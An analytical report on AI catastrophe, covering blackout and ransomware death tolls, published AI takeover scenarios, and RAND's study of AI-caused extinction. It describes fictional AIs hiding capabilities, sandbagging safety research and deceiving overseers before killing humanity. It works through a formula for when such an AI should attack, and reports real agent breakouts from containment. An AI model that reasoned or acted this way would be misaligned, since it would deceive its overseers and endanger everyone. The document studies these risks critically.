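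Official death counts for blackouts tend to be too low, because death certificates rarely record the outage. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the blackout.

On 28 April 2025 a technical failure cut off nearly all power in mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Officials attributed eight deaths to it, half of them from fumes or fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for things like temperature, public holidays and COVID-19. They found 167 excess deaths in Spain from 28 to 30 April, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

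Over the whole week, the Spanish increase was no longer clear either. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* used a different model and found much the same pattern, with 84 and 83 excess deaths on the two days after the blackout.

The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted for days in freezing weather, and many people also lost their water. Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022) reports that the state counted 246 deaths from the storm and the blackout, including 161 from cold and 25 from existing illnesses that got worse, for instance because dialysis or oxygen stopped. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports that the statistician Ariel Karlinsky estimated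 814 excess deaths. He found no such excess in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their power, which suggests that the outage caused most of the deaths.

The deadliest of these cases is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the electricity grid in September 2017. Much of the island went without power for months, though estimates of how long vary. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only nine of 68 hospitals had power back after a month, and that about half of residents had their water and sanitation interrupted.

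The first official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) finds 1,650 extra deaths in a simple comparison with the same months a year earlier, which doesn't allow for the many people who left the island. A review it cites that did allow for them suggests 3,000 to 3,500. The increase was in deaths from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's, sepsis and other illnesses that need regular care. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* gives a higher estimate of 4,645 deaths and attributes 9.5% of them to a lack of electricity for breathing equipment.

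The hurricane also brought floods and wrecked roads, so not all of these people died because the power was off. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* isolates the effect of losing power better, by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power in Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. Deaths were roughly 25% higher within a week in the homes that lost power, and about 10% higher within 30 days.

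The table also includes New York City's blackout of August 2003, for which *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* gives about 90 excess deaths. The last column shows deaths divided by each place's population.

| Outage | Duration | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | About 3 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to two days | About 90 | About 11 |
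| Texas, 2021 | Several days | 814 | About 28 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months | 3,000–3,500 | About 1,000 |

The longer outages killed a larger share of the population. This suggests that duration matters a great deal, but four events in such different weather can't establish a rule.

### Ransomware in hospitals

The best evidence on deaths from actual cyberattacks comes from hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, with a database of 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

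Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the risk of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from about 3.7%, for patients who were there when it began. Because these patients tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, the researchers measured the difference between the two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked. When they instead used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%.

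The size of the increase depends on which hospitals serve as the comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found an increase of only 0.77 points, barely distinguishable from chance, when they used their main comparison group. They found an increase in both versions, though, and it was larger when attacks forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay care.

The one-third increase in deaths applies to a small group of people for a short time. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes an estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate leaves out younger patients and many people with private insurance, but even a total several times higher would be spread over dozens of separate attacks.

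Other research also finds real but limited harm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries and identifies two groups at particular risk: people with time-critical emergencies, such as strokes and cardiac arrests, and people whose treatment depends on digital systems, such as cancer patients. A 2024 attack on a British pathology provider reportedly led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. Confirmed deaths are probably an undercount, because hospitals may discourage staff from speaking out and an attack can disable the system for reporting harm.

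### What a death toll of millions would require

The blackout in Spain was very broad, but nothing important was broken, so operators had restored about 99% of demand by seven the next morning. The outage in Puerto Rico lasted for months but was confined to an island of a little over three million people. An outage would have to be both broad and long to kill millions of people, and none of these events was both.

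The arithmetic is simple:

deaths = people affected × extra deaths per person

At Puerto Rico's rate of about one extra death per thousand people, a blackout would have to leave a billion people without power for months to kill a million. If the whole United States lost power for that long, the same rate would give about 340,000 deaths, which is well short of a million but would be one of the worst disasters in the country's history.

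The death rate might well be higher in a national outage. Some dialysis companies shipped water filters, generators and medical supplies to Puerto Rico from the American mainland, and a whole country without power would have fewer places to get such help. Food could run short once warehouses, refrigeration and fuel pumps stopped working, and dirty water could cause epidemics. Nobody knows how fast deaths would rise under these conditions, since none of the outages in the table led to mass starvation. Anyone who claims millions would die has to argue for a much higher death rate than in past blackouts, not just scale up their death tolls to a country's population.

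For an outage to last long enough to cause mass death, repairs would also have to fail. Staff can usually restore software from backups or replace it, so a long outage probably requires physical damage to equipment that is hard to replace. Software can cause such damage. Chin gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant in a 2010 attack. But Stuxnet damaged only one type of machine at one site. To black out a country for months, an attacker would have to destroy many types of machine at many sites, faster than people could repair or bypass them.

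### Whether AI changes this

The best argument that it does is about simultaneous attacks. McGlave and colleagues found that when criminals shut down a hospital, nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients it would have treated, and deaths at those nearby hospitals didn't detectably rise. They could absorb the patients partly because only about 4% of American hospitals were attacked in the six years of the study. If every hospital in a region were shut down in the same week, patients would have nowhere else to go, and the increase in deaths measured in the study would be a poor guide to how many people would die.

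Skilled attackers are scarce, which limits how many places they can hit at once. A model that works without supervision could remove that limit. OpenAI based its High threshold on this concern.

AI could also shorten the time that defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and its use, and an attacker could strike again while crews were making repairs. Past outages provide little evidence about recovery under repeated attack, because nobody was working against the repair crews in Spain or Texas. Ransomware gangs, unlike attackers who want people to die, have a reason to let their victims recover, because they want to be paid.

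The first of three main arguments on the other side is that people can often keep a service going without computers. When ransomware hit a large American hospital chain in 2020, staff switched to paper for everything. In the study of 74 attacks, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week but was back to normal within three weeks. Many utilities can also run at least some equipment by hand, although this gets harder if they cut the staff who know how.

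The second barrier is that infrastructure varies a lot, so a method that works at one plant may fail at the next. This barrier is weaker than it used to be, because a model at the Critical level can, by definition, find flaws in many different systems and could adapt an attack to each. Variety still slows the attacker down, since causing lasting damage requires knowledge of the particular machines as well as a way in.

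The third argument is that defenders can use the same tools. AISI reports that its engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security problems in a test version of its own research platform, and that they found and fixed several. OpenAI was also telling software maintainers about previously unknown flaws that Astra had found. Defenders may also have better models than most attackers for now. According to AISI, a joint British and American evaluation in July 2026 found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

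But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. McGlave and colleagues note that hospitals may be slow to update old software, and a utility can't always shut down a plant to install a patch. OpenAI also admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate defensive work. Defenders therefore benefit most where they can make changes quickly, which hospitals and waterworks often can't.

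AI will probably make attacks more frequent and could make simultaneous outages across a region considerably more likely. The death toll depends mostly on how long outages last, and there is much less evidence that AI would make them last for months.

### Which death tolls are plausible

A cyberattack could plausibly kill more than 50 people, the threshold in the state laws. A single hospital attack would usually fall short on deaths alone, but a winter blackout lasting several days could easily exceed the threshold. The Texas blackout, which was not caused by an attack, killed several times that number.

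Thousands of deaths, the level that OpenAI calls severe harm, are also plausible. At the Texas death rate, a blackout of several days across the whole United States would kill about 9,000 people. That is a rough upper figure for such an outage, since the entire country is unlikely to freeze at once. A months-long outage in a single large region could also kill thousands. Either outage would require a far more successful attack than any on record, though the deaths could all come from known causes.

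Hundreds of thousands of deaths would require a national outage lasting months. Millions of deaths would also require a breakdown in food or water supplies that neither governments nor neighbouring countries could relieve. No published evidence shows that an AI system could cause either. The most worrying new evidence would be a test in which a model caused lasting damage to many kinds of industrial equipment despite active defenders, because such damage could prolong an outage.

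## Sudden killing by a superintelligent AI

Some researchers fear that a superintelligent AI could kill nearly everyone for reasons of its own. In most scenarios with pathogens, missiles or hacked power stations, by contrast, people start the attack or make the fatal mistake, and AI makes either one easier. The superintelligent AI would behave well for months or years, gain the means to act in the physical world, and then kill billions of people before they understood what was happening. The warnings by Coxon and Hubinger come closest to this scenario, which Marcus said nobody had explained well.

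Four texts describe it in enough detail to compare:

- MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in 2022. He co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now hosts a revised version. The essay lists reasons to expect that AI will be lethal, and the killing itself takes up only a few paragraphs.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, includes a story about Sable, a model made by a fictional company called Galvanic.
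- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed chronicle of the next few years by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. People stay in control in one of its two endings. In the other, the "race" ending, an American company keeps using a suspect model because a Chinese rival is close behind, and everyone dies in 2030.
- Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a short story about a model called U3.

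### Why an AI would wait and then strike once

The argument starts with an AI whose goals conflict with human survival. A goal here is an outcome that a system's actions reliably work towards, so the AI doesn't need to hate anyone. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that nobody yet knows how to give the right ones to a system much smarter than its makers. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. An AI that was indifferent to people would therefore have reason to get rid of them, both because they use land and energy that it could use and because they might switch it off.

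The AI Futures Project describes how such goals might arise. Its fictional model, Agent-4, is trained mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and its trainers can reward honesty only where they can check it. Agent-4 comes to treat honesty as a constraint, much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present this as a guess and acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals advanced AI would have.

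If an AI revealed such goals while it was still weak, its makers would retrain it or shut it down. The AI therefore does better to cooperate and hide what it can do. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. AI in Context quotes the passage in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story.

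The AI then has to gain physical means, such as laboratories, robots or people who follow its instructions. It must also decide when to attack. An open war could go badly for it, because people have nuclear weapons and can cut off its electricity. In *AI 2027*, the AI could plausibly attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to unplug it. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that an AI that plans to spread through space loses very little by waiting a few years, while a failed attack could stop it permanently.

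A simple formula shows what this reasoning depends on. Suppose that an attack now would succeed with probability *p*, and an attack after several years of preparation with probability *q*. Let *r* be the chance that in the meantime people discover the plan, replace the AI or build a rival that stops it. If delay has no other cost, waiting is better when

(1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*

For example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success now and a 99% chance later. If *r* is 20%, waiting gives it about a 79% chance, so it should wait. If *r* is 60%, waiting gives it only about a 40% chance, so it should attack now. Half of these early attacks would fail. The failed attacks could still kill many people, but they would also warn everyone else.

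In *AI 2027*, *r* stays low because the AI designs its own successor and runs the company's computer security. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other companies are only a month behind the leader. Close rivals should make waiting riskier, unless the AI systems can agree to work together, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*.

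The argument also does more to explain why the AI waits than why it kills people. By late 2029 in *AI 2027*, everyone knows that the AI would easily win a fight. It kills people in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. A sudden strike might still remove some small risk, but the AI no longer has much reason to fear a war. Other authors don't think a surprise attack is necessary. In one of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems win an open war with the help of human allies.

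### How much of each story the authors argue for

The table compares the stories on the seven parts of a worked-out scenario. "Argued" means the author gives a reason the step would happen or work. "Narrated" means the author describes the step without giving such a reason.

| Part | Yudkowsky's unnamed AI | Sable | Agent-4 and its successors | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | An AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Argued | The same. Argued | The same. Argued | The same. Partly argued |
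| AI capability | Designs microscopic machines that work. Argued from physical limits | Hides its abilities and influences its own training. Partly argued | Runs research, politics and industry better than people can. Argued from trends | Makes rapid advances in biology. Narrated |
| Physical access | A person who doesn't know what they are making. Narrated | People who work for it, and later robots. Narrated | Robot factories that governments approve. Argued with figures | Laboratories that build its designs. Narrated |
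| Cause of death | Not given | Disease. Narrated | Biological weapons, then drones. Narrated | An engineered organism and war. Narrated |
| Reach | The machines copy themselves and spread through the air. Narrated | A pandemic in several waves. Narrated | Silent infection that starts in major cities. Narrated | Contagion, and fighting between states. Narrated |
| Failure of defences | Nobody has any warning. Argued | People rely on AI for treatment. Narrated | People trust the AI, which has captured their institutions. Partly argued | People are busy fighting each other. Narrated |
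| End state | Everyone dies at the same moment. Narrated | The AI uses up the Earth's resources and nobody survives. Argued | Everyone is dead, and the AI expands into space. Narrated | The AI keeps a few survivors. Narrated |

These accounts mostly give arguments for the AI's motive and its reasons for hiding, but they narrate the killing almost entirely without argument. *AI 2027* is very long, with well over a hundred notes, but it covers the deaths in two sentences. Yudkowsky's machines hide in people's bodies and then "strike". He never says what they do, though it isn't hard to imagine a way they could kill.

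Only Yudkowsky's essay and *AI 2027* describe a single sudden strike. Sable's pandemic comes in several waves, and Clymer's scenario combines a disease with a war, so in both stories people have time to realise that something is terribly wrong, even if they don't know what.

A sudden strike is also risky for the AI because it can't rehearse a worldwide attack. Yudkowsky usually raises this problem about people. He argues that humanity has to align a dangerously intelligent AI on the "first critical try", since nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. If a weapon that had never been used killed 99% of people, about 80 million would survive, and they would know they were under attack. In *AI 2027*, drones deal with the survivors. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligent AI would need much less evidence than people do to succeed the first time. That is plausible for problems an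 AI can simulate accurately, but less so for predicting how a disease spreads among billions of people.

### What the authors claim for their stories

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, makes the strongest claim, since it aims for "predictive accuracy" and presents its scenario as a best guess. The project is much less sure of the later parts. It says the forecast is better grounded up to the end of 2026, and it compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. In November 2025, the project added a note saying it didn't know when AI would reach human level. When *AI 2027* was published, the project considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

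Yudkowsky offers his story as a "lower bound" on what a superintelligent AI could do. If his example turned out to be impossible, he could say that the AI would find another method. He and Soares also say that the story of Sable "isn't a prediction". In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they explain that each choice in the story may seem plausible, but that a few such choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the route. Clymer also says that his story is not a prediction, but he calls it his worst nightmare and thinks it disturbingly plausible.

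On another page of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares still call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, though they add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Their claim is also conditional. A sympathetic reviewer explains in *Book Review* that it means everyone dies if anybody builds superintelligence with techniques and under conditions like today's. The reviewer agrees, but would add the word "probably".

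Yudkowsky seems to have since dropped the term "diamondoid bacteria", his name for the microscopic machines, after it drew a lot of criticism. The video version of the Sable story also removes several abilities that today's leading models lack. The book's Sable thinks in long strings of numbers instead of words and works as one mind across 200,000 chips, while the video's Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of a current language model. AI in Context takes this to show that a dangerous situation might not require a breakthrough in design. The change makes the early steps of the story easier to believe, but it doesn't make the pandemic more plausible.

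### What AI agents did in 2026

There is now some evidence, but only for the early steps. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment commissioned by governments, judged that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Scribner, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods on their own, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems, and resisting attempts to shut them down.

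OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face and, Reuters reported, hijacked a German website in a previously undisclosed breakout. In September, OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's critical level for hacking.

These events show that AI agents can get past the measures meant to contain them and act on other people's computers without permission. In early 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that this would soon happen outside a test. Anyone who cites the February judgement should therefore give its date, at least where it concerns evading oversight and getting access to real systems.

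The incidents are much weaker evidence about goals. An agent may break out because it has its own aims or because it is trying too hard to finish an assigned task, and the break-in could look the same from outside. Both kinds of behaviour are dangerous, but only the first resembles Agent-4 or Sable. Neither incident involved a plan that an agent kept hidden for years.

The public hears about AI breakouts only when somebody finds and discloses them, and disclosure can come late, as it did in the German case. The two known breakouts therefore don't show that AI agents are bad at hiding, and there could be other cases that were better hidden. But the two breakouts are evidence that the first sign of trouble need not be everyone's death, because they were warnings from systems far too weak to carry out such an attack.

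### The dispute over nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI gets an unsuspecting person to assemble a tiny factory, which makes machines smaller than a cell. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, and spread around the world before they strike. The AI would need no army of robots, hardly any human helpers, and no building site that anyone could notice. The story therefore depends on whether the AI could invent such machines quickly.

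A computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale examined the idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The closest real research was a project from the early 2000s to build diamond-like structures atom by atom with a mechanical tool. Its members hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. Nearly all of their work was theoretical, and even the simulations ran into trouble. In one, the tool was supposed to leave a pair of atoms on a surface but failed four times out of five. A later paper by the project's supporters claimed that a better simulation solved this problem.

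Only one experimental team joined the project, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham. The group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface, then switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. Moriarty told the physicist that science was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. The physicist guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all, and noted that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

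This history is good evidence of how hard the problem is for people, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a superintelligent AI, as one commenter objected. The commenter thought the question was whether a million superintelligent systems could solve the problem within a few years. The commenter gave a 50% chance that some kind of very powerful nanofactory would appear, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. The physicist put the chance for diamond-like machines between 0% and 10%, even with a million such systems at work. Both admitted that their numbers were guesses.

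They disagreed most about experiments. The physicist argued that exact simulation is too hard, so somebody would have to make and test the materials. If the AI relied on human laboratories, it would have to work at human speed. If it used automated laboratories, people would first have to build them, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter replied that the AI would do the thinking and need people only for physical work, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two to build if a whole country helped. That may be true, but the plan would then lack the secrecy of Yudkowsky's version, in which one person assembles the first factory without knowing what it is.

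A better reply from Yudkowsky is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out those shapes without impossibly large computers, and he notes that they ask this less often now. AlphaFold is a good reason to be wary of calling a scientific problem too hard for AI. But it learned from many thousands of protein structures measured in laboratories over decades, and no such collection exists for self-copying machines made of new materials.

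The AI might instead build something softer and closer to living cells, which certainly can copy themselves. Another commenter explained that the stiffness of diamond-like material would let each tiny part work precisely. Without it, steps often fail, and the machine needs ways to repair itself, as cells do. Such a weapon would have much in common with an engineered pathogen, and it would be similarly hard to predict how it would behave outside the laboratory.

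The foundation Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing some years ago and found little consensus on whether it is feasible or when it might arrive. Surprisingly little work has been done since. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be to develop particular technologies such as nanotechnology.

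Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI systems available, and estimating how long they would need to build it. This could be useful even though nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the debate could focus on what greater intelligence would add. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis like this, which is about solar power.

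### Power, chips and factories

Without nanotechnology, the AI depends on the people it would kill. It runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. Replacement chips come from a long supply chain with few alternatives. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. If everyone who works in these industries died tomorrow, power stations would soon run out of fuel or break down, and the AI would stop working. RAND researchers list the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

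This dependence is one of the strongest objections to a sudden killing in the near future. But an AI might attack anyway if it misjudged its own needs or had a goal that didn't require it to survive. The objection will also get weaker as robots take over more of the work.

*AI 2027* accepts the objection, and in its story the AI's dependence on humans ends over about two years. According to the AI Futures Project's short summary, the AI releases its weapon only once there are enough robots. The United States and China each set up special economic zones because each fears the other's weapons. The AI designs the factories and directs human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

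Kokotajlo and his co-authors support this pace with historical comparisons and rough calculations. Car factories switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War, and they assume that an AI could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. They also estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year but weighs well under a million tons, so a robot factory might reproduce its own weight in less than a year. They note that plants and insects can double in number within weeks.

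The comparison by weight leaves out the hardest part, which is reproducing the supply chain. A car factory doesn't make factories, and it relies on thousands of other companies for steel, chips and motors. A robot economy would have to replace those companies' equipment and mines as well. The authors expect it to trade with people until it can do this, which is reasonable but gives people more time in which they could cut the robot economy off. Epoch AI considers growth rates in nature weak evidence, because they show that physical things can double quickly but not that AI-run factories would.

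The story's own figures allow another check. If the zones made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output doubled every year, they would add about 32 million robots by the middle of 2030, when the AI kills everyone. That is less than one robot for every hundred of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If output doubled every six months, they would add about 60 million.

The AI wouldn't need to replace every worker, since it has no use for restaurants or schools, and robots can work day and night. The scenario also predicts that growth will speed up as the robots improve. Even so, a few tens of millions of robots would have to run mines, power grids and chip factories around the world without human help. For that to be possible, either the number of robots would have to grow much faster than doubling every year, or each robot would have to do the work of a great many people.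 A later date would make the scenario more believable and give people more time to change course.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

Yudkowsky's AI escapes notice because its preparations are tiny, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* builds its factories openly because people want them. Its robots bring economic growth, new medicines and an advantage over the enemy, so people mistake the signs of danger for success. The physicist who criticised the nanotechnology story thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project, because someone who worked on it would tell others. That is a good objection to a scenario with a secret laboratory, but a weaker one when the government has paid for the factory and opened it publicly.

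In *AI 2027*, researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests that it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry, and Congress demands answers. A committee of company leaders and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the model because the evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese company is only two months behind.

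That vote is easier to believe than most of what follows, since people often take risks to stay ahead of a rival. But people would have to keep making similar choices for more than two years, while the AI spreads from one company into the armed forces, the government and then most of industry. During that time, a serious accident, a change of government or a failed attempt by a weaker AI could change their minds. The story avoids this problem by having nothing go visibly wrong. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly says that the book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a hostile AI would succeed.

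Real companies have shown some willingness to slow down. OpenAI did so for a few weeks in August, though it was worried about Astra's hacking ability, not about whether the model was secretly working against the company. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee decides to slow down with the same inconclusive evidence about Agent-4 and the same rival two months behind.

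## Why killing billions differs from killing everyone

A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 82 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. Many scenarios stop once nearly everyone has died, perhaps because that already sounds like the end of humanity.

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could kill everyone. It tests the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it the same month in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted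 a scenario as extinction only if everyone died, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society wasn't enough.

One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The researchers examined three scenarios: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer and his colleagues supposed that an AI could somehow launch all 12,000-plus of the world's nuclear warheads, and concluded that some people would still survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even with the worst choice of targets, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

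Such a meteor might not kill every human today. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the research, notes that some scholars expect a few populations would survive. Under the highest famine estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people would be left without food, but a billion or more would still survive. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on which estimate of the soot reaching the stratosphere is right.

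The RAND researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. That finding is about extinction and does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, points out that the same report describes how AI could lead to nuclear use by deceiving officials or by taking control of nuclear systems without authorisation, and treats both as serious risks.

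### Counting the survivors of a pandemic

The researchers were less sure about disease. They thought engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. Many virologists would consider this an overestimate, but assuming it helps identify what else would have to go wrong.

Suppose that a disease infects all of the world's 8.2 billion people and kills 99.99% of them:

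8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer puts the number needed to revive the species at a few thousand. Each extra nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten, so the disease would need at least two more:

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

No known disease infects everyone, however. If *N* is the world's population, *a* the share of people whom the disease infects, and *f* the share of those people who die, then

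survivors = *N* × (1 − *a* × *f*)

Suppose the disease kills everyone it infects, but one person in a thousand never catches it. Then 8.2 million people survive, ten times as many as in the first example. Making the disease deadlier can't reduce that number, because it already kills everyone it infects. To leave only a few thousand people, it would have to miss fewer than one person in a million.

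Once a disease is deadly enough, whether it kills everyone depends more on isolation than on lethality. Vermeer calls isolation the key limitation of the scenario. Communities would cut themselves off if a disease threatened the whole species, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way. A silent infection like the one in *AI 2027* would give them much less warning, but it would still have to reach places that outsiders rarely visit.

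People who avoid infection would also be in a better position than people who survive it, because their communities would stay intact. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 at random would leave about one survivor in a town of 10,000, while an island it never reached would still have its families, boats and doctor.

Vermeer and his colleagues could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk but didn't rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. He cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. That was one of the worst mortality disasters on record, but far from extinction.

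### How few people could rebuild the species

Vermeer's figure of a few thousand fits a rule of thumb in conservation biology. By this rule, a species needs an effective population size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to stay genetically flexible in the long term. Effective population size is roughly the number of individuals who contribute to the next generation's genetic diversity. The real population has to be larger, since not everyone has children. For humans, The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* converts these figures to 250–500 and 2,500–5,000 people.

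Other methods give very different answers. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a survey of 102 vertebrate populations in which the median minimum viable population was 5,816 adults. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin calculated that 98 people could carry enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that the crew of a self-sustaining colony would need 14,000 people. He told Euronews' *How many humans would it take to keep our species alive* (2018) that a purely genetic minimum leaves out real-world concerns.

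Some very small populations have recovered. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* gives the lowest recorded population of each of 128 Amazonian peoples after contact with outsiders. The median was 108 people, and several groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. But the sample contains only peoples who survived contact, so it can't show how often groups that small die out. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* describes a genetic study which found that human ancestors may have dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago.

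Whether the minimum is 98 people or 14,000 hardly affects the argument about extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.9998% of humanity to leave fewer than 14,000 people, and about 99.999999% to leave fewer than 98. Both figures exceed the 99.99% in Vermeer's example, which would leave 820,000 survivors, more than 50 times Smith's minimum.

Whether the survivors can find one another matters more. If 820,000 people lived in 1,000 groups that never met, each group would have 820 members. By the rule of thumb, that is enough to avoid inbreeding for a while but too few for the long term. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from losing the ability to reproduce. If only elderly people were left, humanity might have no future, but it would not be extinct until they died.

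The RAND researchers warn that even a viable population, if much smaller than today's, would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so its risk of extinction could be high. *Population After a Catastrophe* examines the same long-term danger and argues that preventing disasters that shrink humanity this much should rank alongside preventing existential ones.

Natural disasters alone probably wouldn't add much to the survivors' risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years would be about 1%. The survivors would be in more danger from whatever caused the catastrophe, such as a ruined climate or an AI that was still hunting them, which is unlike anything the genus has faced before.

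### Heating the planet

Living far from other people offers little protection if the whole planet becomes too hot. Vermeer and his colleagues don't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide. Industry can produce them on a large scale, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a smaller amount of these gases than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

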